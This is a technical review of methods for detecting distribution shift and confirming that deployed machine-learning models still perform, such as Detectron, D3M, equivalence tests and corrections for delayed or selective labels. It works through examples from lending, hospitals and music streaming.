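A second version replaces the disagreement rate with the entropy of the models' averaged predictions and uses a KS test to compare old and current values. The table compares how often this version and two methods from earlier sections detected three real shifts at the 5% level.

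| Method | New photographs, 10 / 50 cases | Tissue slides from other hospitals, 10 / 50 | Heart patients from other health systems, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| Detectron | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

Detectron almost always detected the shift from ten slides. The photographs came from CIFAR-10.1, which its creators collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, so most tests barely detected the difference. Detectron does not estimate how much accuracy the model has lost, although its disagreement rate roughly follows the share of wrong predictions.

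All three shifts lowered accuracy, so these results don't show whether Detectron ignores harmless ones. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that it often raises an alarm for those too. They illustrate this with a model that classifies every case correctly, both before and after the inputs move to a new region. A flexible second model can change its decision boundary in that region, where no old labels constrain it, and disagree with the first. Detectron then raises an alarm even though the first model makes no mistakes. Detectron can also miss a harmful shift if the model type is too simple for the second model to change its boundary in this way, because the two models then don't disagree.

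Amoukou and colleagues also ran Detectron on US health survey data, where about 60% of its alarms in the larger windows were false. But in runs with 100 cases and no shift, it raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700, when a test at the 5% level should raise about 85. The calibration step evidently failed in their set-up, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how a properly calibrated Detectron responds to harmless shifts.

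### D3M and harmless shifts

Detectron needs the training data and a round of new training for every window, which is awkward for a hospital that may not keep old patient records next to the deployed model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M, and they aim to keep it silent when a shift does no harm. It has three stages:

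1. **Train.** Developers give the model a final layer that produces a probability distribution over possible scores for each case, instead of one fixed set of scores.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw many small samples of held-out cases. For each sample, they generate a number of alternative sets of predictions from the distribution, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's normal predictions.
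3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same maximum for the current window and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values.

D3M detected the three shifts in the table above 40%, 89% and 38% of the time with 10 cases, and 74%, 99% and 69% of the time with 50. These rates are less favourable than they look next to Detectron's, because D3M ran at the 10% level, while the rates for the older methods in the D3M paper are those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

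The researchers prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M with two classes and no concept drift. If a shift is not "deteriorating", the false alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, regardless of the number of current cases. If a shift is deteriorating, the idealised monitor detects it given enough data, except when alternative models already disagree as much on the old data as on the new. In that case the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate, however many cases arrive. A more accurate deployed model makes this exception less likely.

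By their definition, a shift is "deteriorating" if some alternative model that is accurate enough on old data disagrees with the deployed model more often on new data than on old. Under their assumptions, every shift that raises the error rate fits this definition. But the definition also covers the case that Amoukou and colleagues illustrated, where the deployed model stays right and only the alternative goes wrong.

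Nguyen, Shui and colleagues state that the two ideas coincide if disagreement rises by at least twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs, plus a margin. No shift can meet this condition while the models stay fixed, because a rate can then change by at most the distance itself. For the lender's shift to 40/30/30, disagreement can rise by at most 10 points, but the condition requires more than 20. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that there will be no alarm whenever accuracy holds up.

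Their hospital experiment is better evidence. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored it on later records in half-year windows. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the older methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in older ones, performance dropped and all the methods raised alarms. The experiment used one hospital dataset, and the harmless change was gradual. In the earlier benchmark, which covered more datasets, the disagreement method CALD often raised alarms on harmless shifts.

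### Sequential detection with estimated errors

Detectron and D3M wait for a full window. Amoukou and colleagues check after every case, building on the monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks a deployed model's true errors and needs each label immediately. They replace the missing errors with predictions from a second model:

1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the inputs.
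2. On further labelled cases, choose what counts as a high true error and what counts as a high predicted error. Among the pairs of thresholds for which at most 20% of flagged cases are false flags, pick the pair that catches the most truly high errors.
3. After deployment, track the share of cases that the second model flags.
4. Subtract the old share of false flags. The result is a lower limit on the current share of high errors.
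5. Raise an alarm when this limit, after an allowance for random variation, exceeds the old share of high errors plus a tolerance.

Suppose 12% of the lender's old cases had high errors. The second model flagged 10% of all old cases, made up of 8% that did have high errors and 2% that didn't. If it now flags 18% of cases, subtracting the 2% of false flags means at least 16% should have high errors. That is above the old 12%, so the lender gets an alarm. The second model can be quite inaccurate as long as it tends to rank cases with high errors above those with low errors.

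Step 4 relies on the assumption that false flags make up no larger a share of current cases than of old ones. Under this assumption, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime stays below a level the operator chooses, as with a test martingale. In the researchers' own experiments, the assumption held only about half the time, though when it failed, the share of false flags had often risen by less than one percentage point. The assumption fails when a harmless shift brings in more of the cases that the second model wrongly flags. Concept drift alone causes missed alarms instead, because the flags don't respond to it.

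In their main experiments, Amoukou and colleagues used a more sensitive version, which compares the lower limit with the 8% of cases that the second model correctly flagged before, instead of with all 12%. Leaving aside random variation, this version raises an alarm once flags exceed 10% of cases, compared with 14% for the first version. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the high errors that the second model catches.

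They generated 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. The second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, yet the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the 83% measures how well predicted errors can substitute for true ones.

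Natural changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained income models on 2014 census data from single US states and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. On average, its alarms came about 430 cases after the change. Because any rise in error counted as harmful, some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter. On the health data that had caused problems for Detectron, the monitor detected between 40% and 74% of harmful shifts, depending on the size of the window, with at most 4% false alarms. Detectron detected at least 96%. An operator who can investigate only a few alarms would prefer the monitor by Amoukou and colleagues, but it misses too many harmful shifts to be the only safeguard.

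### The estimators of 2026

Most of these methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own outputs or those of closely related models, which may share its mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method that adds an outside model, either CLIP or SigLIP. Both are large models trained on images and captions from many sources. FRAP rescales the outside model's scores to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the deployed model's, and averages the two predictions for each image, giving more weight to the more confident one. It then applies ATC's threshold procedure to the deployed model's agreement with this average instead of to its confidence. The assumption is that the outside model captures information about the new images that the deployed model misses.

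Li and colleagues compared FRAP with older estimators in 18 image settings, using models from different stages of training. The table shows average errors in percentage points. The importance weighting in the first row groups cases only by the model's confidence, so it is much cruder than weighting by known bands.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, natural changes | ImageNet, artificial alterations | Average of 18 settings |
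|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting by confidence | 6.9 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| Average confidence | 2.0 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| Disagreement of two models | 25.1 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 14.9 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 13.8 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| COTT | 13.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 10.6 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 12.4 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

FRAP with CLIP has the lowest average error, but only 0.2 points below COTT, a method based on matching predictions to expected class shares. Switching from CLIP to SigLIP raises the error by more than that. CLIP helped greatly with CIFAR-10's everyday objects but little with handwritten digits, where plain average confidence beat every other method in the table. When Li and colleagues replaced the outside model's predictions with random ones, the average error rose by only about 1.6 points, to 8.1, so most of FRAP's accuracy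 comes from the threshold procedure rather than from CLIP's knowledge.

The table also shows how much an estimator's measured error depends on the test. ATC's error on natural changes to CIFAR-10 was 2.9 points in the study that introduced it and 12.7 points in the study by Li and colleagues, possibly because they included models that had not finished training. An operator therefore can't take a published error figure as the likely error for another model.

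*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses COTT's approach, for detectors that must distinguish targets such as ships from clutter, the unwanted echoes from the surroundings. Suppose 20% of echoes in the training data were targets. Conditions change, and the detector now reports a target in 50% of echoes, with 95% confidence in every prediction. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 5%, but if targets still make up 20% of echoes, at least 30% of its predictions must be wrong.

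Their method, POT, assigns labels to the echoes in the old class shares, making the average gap between the detector's predicted probabilities and the labels as small as possible. That average gap is the estimated error rate. In this example, 70% of the echoes get a label that matches the detector's prediction, with a gap of 0.05 each, and 30% get one that doesn't, with a gap of 0.95. The estimated error rate is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 32%. Zang and colleagues prove that average confidence is equivalent to finding the smallest gap when the class shares can take any values, so its error estimate can never be higher than POT's. On measured echoes from a cargo ship and steel buoys, POT and a version of it with a threshold consistently gave better estimates than the older methods.

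POT assumes that the class shares have not changed. If half of the echoes came from targets and the detector classified every echo correctly, POT would still report an error rate of 32%. The assumption is reasonable for a radar whose background changes while the traffic stays much the same, but a poor one for a lender in a recession, when the share of defaults is likely to change.

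## How can one confirm that the assumptions still hold?

To confirm that a model still works, an operator has to show that any loss of accuracy is smaller than a stated amount. A test that finds no drift doesn't show this, because it may have had too little data. Suppose the lender learns the outcomes of 200 randomly chosen loans, and the model was wrong on 24 of them, or 12%. An ordinary test of whether the error rate has risen above 9.5% gives a one-sided p-value of 0.11, which is not significant. But the upper 95% confidence limit for the current error rate is 15.8%, so the data are also compatible with a serious loss of accuracy.

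With 200 labels, the ordinary test would detect a true rise to 11.5% only about a quarter of the time. Fewer labels would lower that chance further, so an operator who wants a clean result can make one more likely by labeling less data.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

A better test takes as its null hypothesis that the model has become unacceptably worse, meaning that its error rate has risen by at least a margin the operator chose before seeing the data. The operator declares the model acceptable only if the data reject this hypothesis. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes this as inverting the burden of proof. If the lender has too few labels, the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, which confirms neither that the model is still acceptable nor that it has become unacceptably worse.

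A non-inferiority test limits change only in the harmful direction, while an equivalence test limits it in both. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) bases both tests on a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The two values are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, and the new value is non-inferior if the interval stays within the margin on the harmful side. The guide recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of a round number. For the lender, this could be the error rate at which its loans stop making a profit.

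Equivalence tests also work for inputs, which need no labels. If band C's share is still exactly 20%, the lender needs about 1,500 applications to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the share is within three percentage points of 20%.

Showing that a whole distribution is close to the old one takes far more data. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) proves that, for fixed tolerances, the number of cases needed grows as n / log n, almost in proportion to the number of categories n. If the test only has to tell an identical distribution from a distant one, the number grows as √n. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, so √n is about 1,000 and n / log n is about 76,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the tolerances. In practice, operators can confirm that a few important shares are stable, but rarely that the entire input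 distribution is.

### How many labels does the lender need?

Suppose the lender wants to show, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, that the error rate is no more than two percentage points above 9.5%. It also wants the test to succeed 80% of the time if the error rate is still 9.5%.

1. With n random labels, the measured error rate has a standard error s of √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is 0.095.
2. The test succeeds if the measured rate is at least 1.645 × s below 11.5%.
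3. For this to happen 80% of the time, the cut-off has to be 0.842 × s above the true rate of 9.5%.
4. The two distances must add up to the margin, so 0.02 = 2.487 × s.

Solving for n gives:

n = 2.487² × 0.095 × 0.905 / 0.02² ≈ 1,330

In a sample of this size, the lender should expect about 126 wrong predictions, and the test succeeds if there are no more than about 134. The stricter test, which uses a 95% interval, has a one-sided significance level of 2.5% and would require about 1,690 labels.

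| Margin, in percentage points | Labels needed if the error rate is still 9.5% | Labels needed if it has risen to 10.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 590 | 890 |
| 2 | 1,330 | 2,470 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 22,300 |
| 0.5 | 21,300 | no number is enough |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. A small rise in the rate, even within the margin, also makes confirmation much harder because the true rate is then closer to the limit.

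These figures treat the old error rate as exact. If the 9.5% comes from 5,000 held-out cases, the lender needs about 1,810 new labels for a margin of two points. If it comes from 1,000 cases, no number of new labels gives 80% power, because the old error rate has a standard error of almost one point. The lender can avoid this problem by testing against a fixed limit of 11.5%, regardless of the old error rate. Dolin and colleagues call this specification threshold testing and recommend it for regulatory requirements.

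The formula also assumes that cases are independent. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops non-inferiority tests for clustered data, where cases come in related groups. If each broker supplies ten of the lender's loans, and errors within a broker's group have a correlation of 0.05, the number of labels needed rises from 1,330 to about 1,930.

The overall error rate can stay the same while the model gets worse in one band. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2% in band A and rises from 20% to 27.5% in band C, the overall rate is still 9.5%. The lender needs about 2,470 labels from band C to confirm that the error rate there has not risen by more than two points.

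*Suitability Filter* (2025) avoids these costs by applying a non-inferiority test to a model's estimated probability of being right on each case. This is the right form of test, but it is valid only if the estimates are well calibrated on the new data. When living costs rose for the lender's band B borrowers, confidence calculated from the forms stayed at 90.5% while accuracy fell to 81.5%. With enough loan applications, a test based on that confidence would almost certainly approve the failing model.

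### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

A single sample of 1,330 labels supports a single decision. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead update the evidence after every label, using a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence limits that are all correct at once with a stated probability. As with a test martingale, the operator can check them at any time. The method works as follows:

1. Use held-out cases to calculate an upper limit for the model's old error rate.
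2. After each new label, calculate a lower limit for its current error rate.
3. Raise an alarm if the current lower limit exceeds the old upper limit plus a tolerance.

The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two sets of limits. This guarantee holds under covariate shift, label shift and concept drift, and one version allows the distribution to keep changing. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer.

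The method used to calculate the limits makes a large difference. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the losses vary, gives an upper limit of 13.8% for the lender's old error rate with 1,000 held-out cases at a 2.5% error probability. Limits that adapt to the variation are tighter. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's main simulation, they added about 2.5 points to an old error rate of about 13%. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor therefore raised an alarm only when the lower limit on the current error rate exceeded roughly 20.5%. The researchers gave the monitor up to 2,000 labelled cases in batches of 50 and repeated this 250 times for each of 20 label shifts. It detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer labels when it used the adaptive limits instead of Hoeffding's.

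When the distribution keeps changing, the monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, so it reacts slowly to failures that begin late. If the lender's model has an error rate of 9.5% for 10,000 loans and then jumps to 18.5%, almost 2,900 more loans pass before even the true average exceeds 11.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each step, but this removes the limit on lifetime false alarms, as e-detectors also do.

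Their null hypothesis is that the model is no worse than the tolerance allows, so the absence of an alarm does not confirm that it is acceptable. To confirm that, the lender could use the same kind of limits in reverse, passing the model once the upper limit for its current error rate is below the lower limit for its old error rate plus the tolerance. Because these limits hold at every moment, they are wider than those for a single planned test, so confirmation takes more labels.

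### Adding predicted labels to true ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, published in February 2026, reduces the number of true labels by combining them with many predicted ones. A second model predicts labels for cases without outcomes, and the monitor uses a few true labels to correct the second model's bias:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by predicted labels + (true error − error judged by predicted labels, both on labelled cases)

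Suppose the second model's labels imply that the lender's model is wrong on 8% of unlabelled loans. On a random sample of labelled loans, they imply an error rate of 7.5%, but the true rate is 11%. Adding the 3.5-point difference to the 8% as a correction gives an estimate of 11.5%. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average because the correction removes that model's bias.

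*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* also multiplies both predicted terms by a weight, which the monitor lowers when past predictions were uninformative. With the best weight and 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one, the variance is multiplied by 1 − (15/16) × r², where r is the correlation between true and predicted errors. The lender then needs about 1,020 labels instead of 1,330 if r is 0.5, and about 320 if r is 0.9.

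The monitor uses these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure and keeps that procedure's guarantee on false alarms. In the experiments, each step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | True error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with gradually increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
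| Same images, the model's own confidence used for the predicted labels | not reported | about step 760 | about step 790 |
| A language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

On the noisy images, a monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm. Adding a second model's labels to the true labels shortened the delay by only about a fifth on the images and an eighth on the questions. With the adaptive weight, alarms on the question task came earlier when the second model was better, at step 450 on average with the strongest model and step 509 with the weakest. The researchers allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, compared with 5% in the loan example, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm.

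The correction requires true labels from a random sample of the same cases that the second model labels. *Time to Retrain?* presents CDSeer, a detector that instead groups recent cases into clusters, asks experts to label at most about 1% of the cases, and spreads those labels to similar ones. CDSeer then trains an "inspector" model on these labels and raises an alarm when the inspector disagrees too often with the deployed model. On a dataset from the telecom company Ericsson, CDSeer's precision was 57.1% higher than that of the best earlier method of this type, with 99% fewer labels. CDSeer can therefore find concept drift with few labels, but disagreement with the inspector is not an unbiased measure of error, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't confirm that the deployed model is accurate.

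### Labels that arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor accepts labels in delayed batches, but its result then describes the cases those labels belong to. A lender that waits a year for outcomes can confirm this December how well the model did on last December's applicants. Prati and de Faria point out that a delay unrelated to the model or the outcome only makes the measured performance lag.

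In lending, how long a label takes to arrive depends on the outcome. Six months after a group of loans is issued, the only labels are defaults, so the model appears to be wrong every time it predicted repayment. The simplest remedy is to wait until all the loans issued in a given month are twelve months old before evaluating the model on them.

Prati and de Faria estimate a model's performance while some labels are still pending. They count each pending case according to its estimated outcome probabilities, then replace the estimate when the true label arrives. They calibrate the probabilities on labels that have already arrived, and the remaining bias depends on how good that calibration is. In their experiments, the correction recovered the true recall (the share of actual positives that a model finds) on some real datasets, but only partly corrected precision and other measures. It also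 lags behind concept drift because the calibration uses old outcomes.

An early outcome can serve as a substitute label. Dolin and colleagues mention hospitals that use readmission within 30 days instead of readmission within 90 days, and a lender could use a missed first payment. As final outcomes arrive, the lender then has to check that missed first payments still predict defaults as well as they used to.

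Input tests may also fail to give a warning before labels arrive. In the mental-health simulation described earlier, where labels came too late for an alarm, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also ran KS tests on the model's three most influential features. All the p-values stayed well above 0.05.

The wait is longer when the outcome is rare. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent and a bank investigates a random 10% of all transactions, only one transaction in 1,000 is a confirmed fraud. By Prati and de Faria's formula, the bank needs a window of about 3,000 transactions, plus those that arrive during the delay, for a 95% chance of including even one confirmed fraud. It needs many more to estimate how often the model misses fraud.

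### Outcomes that nobody observes

A model can look better than it is because the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose the lender approves everyone in band A, 80% of band B and 25% of band C.

| Band | Applicants | Approved | Wrong among approved | Weight | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| B | 300 | 240 | 24 | 1.25 | 30 |
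| C | 200 | 50 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 59 | | 95 |

Among approved applicants, the error rate is 59/790, or 7.5%. Weighting each case by one divided by its chance of approval gives the true rate of 9.5%.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines this correction with importance weighting for covariate shift. If band C has also grown from 20% to 30% of applicants, each approved band C case gets a weight of 4 × 1.5 = 6. Such large weights make the estimate unstable, so the method adds a model that predicts the loss for each new case, and uses the weighted cases only to correct that model's errors. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the loss model, so it is small if either one is accurate.

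They tested the estimator on records from US intensive care units, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, the combined estimator had the least bias at all three. A method that corrected only for the change in patients overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as labelling depended more on patients' characteristics. A method that corrected only for selective labels worked at a hospital with no shift but was biased at the others.

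The study also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, the estimates made without accounting for the change in patients were well below the combined estimate at two hospitals. Nobody knows what the results would have been for the untested patients, so this experiment shows that the choice of method matters, but not which estimate was right.

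The correction assumes that two people with the same recorded features are equally likely to have a label, whatever their outcome. Suppose the lender's loan officers interview band C applicants and approve those who seem most reliable. If the model is wrong on only 10% of those approved, compared with 20% of the whole band, the weighted estimate of its error rate for all applicants is 7.5%, two percentage points too low. Ulichney and Coston state that the available data can't be used to directly test this assumption or the assumption that P(Y|X) is the same in both populations. In their simulations, violating either assumption made every estimator increasingly biased.

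A random audit removes the need for the first assumption. Suppose the lender normally rejects all of band C but approves a random tenth of it, and weights those cases by ten. It needs outcomes from about 5,700 applications to confirm an overall error rate within two points of 9.5%, including about 115 loans it would otherwise have refused. If a fifth of these borrowers default, the audit adds about 23 bad loans. Prati and de Faria note that without such audits, nobody can validate a correction for the rejected group.

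### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted, and 40 of them would be readmitted without further help. Doctors give all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents half of those readmissions. The hospital then observes 20 readmissions, so the model's precision appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although its predictions are as good as before.

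*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that ignoring treated patients can increase false alarms, because untreated patients mostly have a low predicted risk and because doctors' trust in the model changes over time.

A hospital can get an unbiased answer by randomising treatment. Each patient has a known chance of a follow-up appointment, which may be higher for flagged patients but is never 0% or 100%. The analyst weights each patient by one divided by their chance of receiving the treatment they got. Without randomisation, the analyst has to estimate these chances from doctors' past decisions and assume that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Nobody can verify that assumption from the records. The more accurate the model, the more likely doctors are to treat nearly all flagged patients, which leaves almost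 no untreated flagged patients for comparison.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared monitoring methods for such a readmission model in twelve simulated settings. A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change in the whole population, partly because precision had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In some other settings, it was among the slowest.

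Randomisation sped up detection when outcomes changed for patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when they changed for patients without one, because it left fewer patients in that second group. The most powerful method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of several patient groups, and it worked about equally well with and without randomisation. Feng and colleagues therefore consider the version without randomisation a reasonable choice for this model. That version is easier to put into practice, but it still relies on complete records of what influenced treatment. A small miscalibrated group can also set off an alarm while average performance is fine.

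Decisions can also affect the label itself. Feng and colleagues mention that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model had classified as high-risk. The prediction then helps cause the readmission, so the model's measured accuracy is too high.

### Labels whose meaning has changed

Fresh labels can't confirm a model's assumptions if they no longer measure the same thing as the training labels. In the earlier example, a new 90-day definition of default raised band C's default rate from 20% to 30%. A test on the new labels would correctly show that the model now predicts the official outcome less accurately, but not that the new definition is the reason.

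The lender can find the cause by applying both definitions to the same loans. If the old reference loans also have a 30% default rate under the 90-day rule, the rule explains the rise. This requires records of how many days each payment was late, so a lender that stored only "default" or "no default" can't do it. Doctors can likewise relabel a sample of old cases under the new diagnostic criteria. Dolin and colleagues leave changes in the meaning of labels mostly to future work.

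### Which evidence can test which assumption?

| Assumption | Current inputs | Current labels | Experiment or other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs is the same | Yes, within a margin, for chosen features and groups | Add nothing | Not necessary |
| The reference data include every current kind of case | Partly, for the combinations that analysts check | Add nothing | Not necessary |
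| Features have the same units and sources | Can raise suspicion | Can show harm but not its cause | Yes, by sending known records through the pipeline |
| Outcomes depend on inputs as before | No | Yes, within a margin, for cases with known outcomes | Random sampling makes the labels representative |
| Labels mean the same thing | No | No | Yes, by labelling the same cases under both definitions |
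| Cases with labels represent those without | Only as far as recorded features go | No | Yes, by random approvals or audits |
| Acting on predictions does not change outcomes | No | No | Yes, by randomising the action |
| Outcomes still pending will follow the same pattern | No | Not yet | No |

A successful non-inferiority test shows that the error rate is acceptable, but P(Y|X) may still have changed in ways that don't affect that rate. If the chance of default in band A rises from 5% to 8% for half the borrowers and falls to 2% for the rest, the band's average is still 5%. The error rate is what matters to most operators, but a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities also has to test whether those probabilities are still accurate.

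The last row shows the most serious limit for lenders and hospitals. No test available today can confirm how current loans will turn out. A lender can only show that its assumptions held last year and judge whether anything has happened since to make them fail.

### Statistically valid monitoring in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor AI tools using formal tests with error rates stated in advance. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, so patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline. They also note that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical software emphasises statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance.

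One proposal is for a hospital to first test whether the data have changed. If they have, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. If it has, the hospital looks for the affected patients and collects labels from them. One of the proposed tests compares the joint distribution of patients' features and the correctness of predictions, so it can detect errors moving from one group to another even when average performance stays the same.

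The paper considers several alternatives to its own proposal. Models that learn continually can adapt quickly, but they need frequent labels and leave regulators with a model that keeps changing. Bayesian methods require prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods, which check whether new cases are interchangeable with old ones, work poorly when patients resemble each other because they come from the same site or period. This last criticism also applies to the paper's proposal, since its tests assume that patients within each period are independent.

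Testing for drift before testing performance is also open to objection. A hospital with the labels to test for concept drift can use them to test performance directly, and requiring a significant change in the data first can only lower its chance of finding a decline. If the hospital tests only the inputs first, pure concept drift will never trigger the performance test.

The most important problem is that the test Dolin and colleagues recommend for demonstrating sustained performance takes no harmful decline as its null hypothesis, so a model passes unless the data contradict it. Suppose a hospital has 200 labels a year and a margin of two percentage points, and its model's error rate has risen from 9.5% to 13.5%. The model would still pass in about three years out of four. Dolin and colleagues are right to argue for stated error rates and margins, but to demonstrate that a model still works,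 hospitals would have to reverse the hypotheses. With only 200 labels, the reversed test would usually be inconclusive, and the hospital would know that it needs more labels.

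## What should be done when a drift alarm sounds?

The right response to a drift alarm depends on its cause, which the alarm doesn't reveal. If an operator retrains the model on every alarm, the model can learn from data corrupted by a temporary fault and keep making errors after the fault is fixed. It is safer to check the data pipeline first, then find out which features and groups have changed, and estimate or measure the harm before choosing a response. If errors could seriously hurt someone, the operator should switch to a fallback while investigating.

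### Checking the pipeline

The first step is to check the data pipeline, because the checks are quick and a fault there would make every later analysis misleading. Engineers can compare the number of records, the share of missing values, the units and the category codes with those of the reference period. They can also look for software changes made shortly before the alarm and check whether known records still produce the same feature values.

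Splitting the data by source often narrows the search for a cause. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describe a hypothetical tool for detecting bleeding in the brain whose performance falls. The hospital's records show that the problem is limited to one CT scanner and began after a software upgrade. Brady and colleagues also suggest routinely running a fixed set of cases through the tool. Because the cases are the same each time, the software must have changed if the results change, but unchanged results don't rule out a change in the patients.

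Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. Most images that their input monitor flagged as unusual had quality problems that staff could fix. The number of flagged images is less informative, because the method sets its threshold so that slightly under a tenth of images exceed it whatever their quality. At one trust, the researchers couldn't analyse the inputs because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. Operators should therefore save the data behind an alarm as soon as it sounds.

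### Lost listeners or a failed join?

A real change in the population and a pipeline fault can produce identical inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If users lose interest, their recorded listening falls and more of them leave. Recorded listening also falls if there is a fault in the database join, which matches users to their listening events by a shared identifier. When the identifiers don't match, the pipeline fills in zero, although the users are listening as much as ever.

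Suppose 20% of users in the reference data have no recorded listening. Of these, 80% leave, compared with 5% of the others. The model predicts that users with no recorded listening will leave and everyone else will stay, so its error rate is 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 5% = 8%. Now the share with no recorded listening rises to 60%. At least three causes fit that figure:

| Cause | Users who leave | True error rate | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
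|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users have stopped listening | 50% | 14% | 14% | 44% |
| The join fails for half of all users | 20% | 44% | 14% | 44% |
| 40% have stopped, and the join fails for a third of all users | 35% | 29% | 14% | 44% |

The last two columns show estimates that need no current labels. Importance weighting, described in the previous sections, gives each inactive user in the old data a weight of 3 and each active user a weight of 0.5. It assumes that people with no recorded listening are as likely to leave as they used to be, which is true only if they have actually stopped listening.

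Optimal transport instead assumes that the recorded features changed while the outcomes did not. It works as follows:

1. For every reference case i and current case j, calculate a cost d(i, j), which is larger the more their features differ.
2. Choose how much of each reference case to move to each current case, written γ(i, j), so that the total Σ γ(i, j) × d(i, j) is as small as possible. Every reference case has to be used up, and every current case has to be filled.
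3. Give each current case the labels of the reference cases that moved to it.
4. Compare the model's current predictions with these labels.

In the example, the plan that moves users the least leaves the 20% who are inactive in place and moves half of the active ones to zero listening. The moved users keep their old labels, so only 5% of them leave and the model is wrong about the other 95%. This estimate matches what happens when a join fails, but it is far too pessimistic if the users have really lost interest.

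Leest and colleagues tested both estimators on data from the streaming service KKBOX. They simulated a change in behaviour by drawing more low-activity users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of users. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 draws. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Simulated change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
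|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

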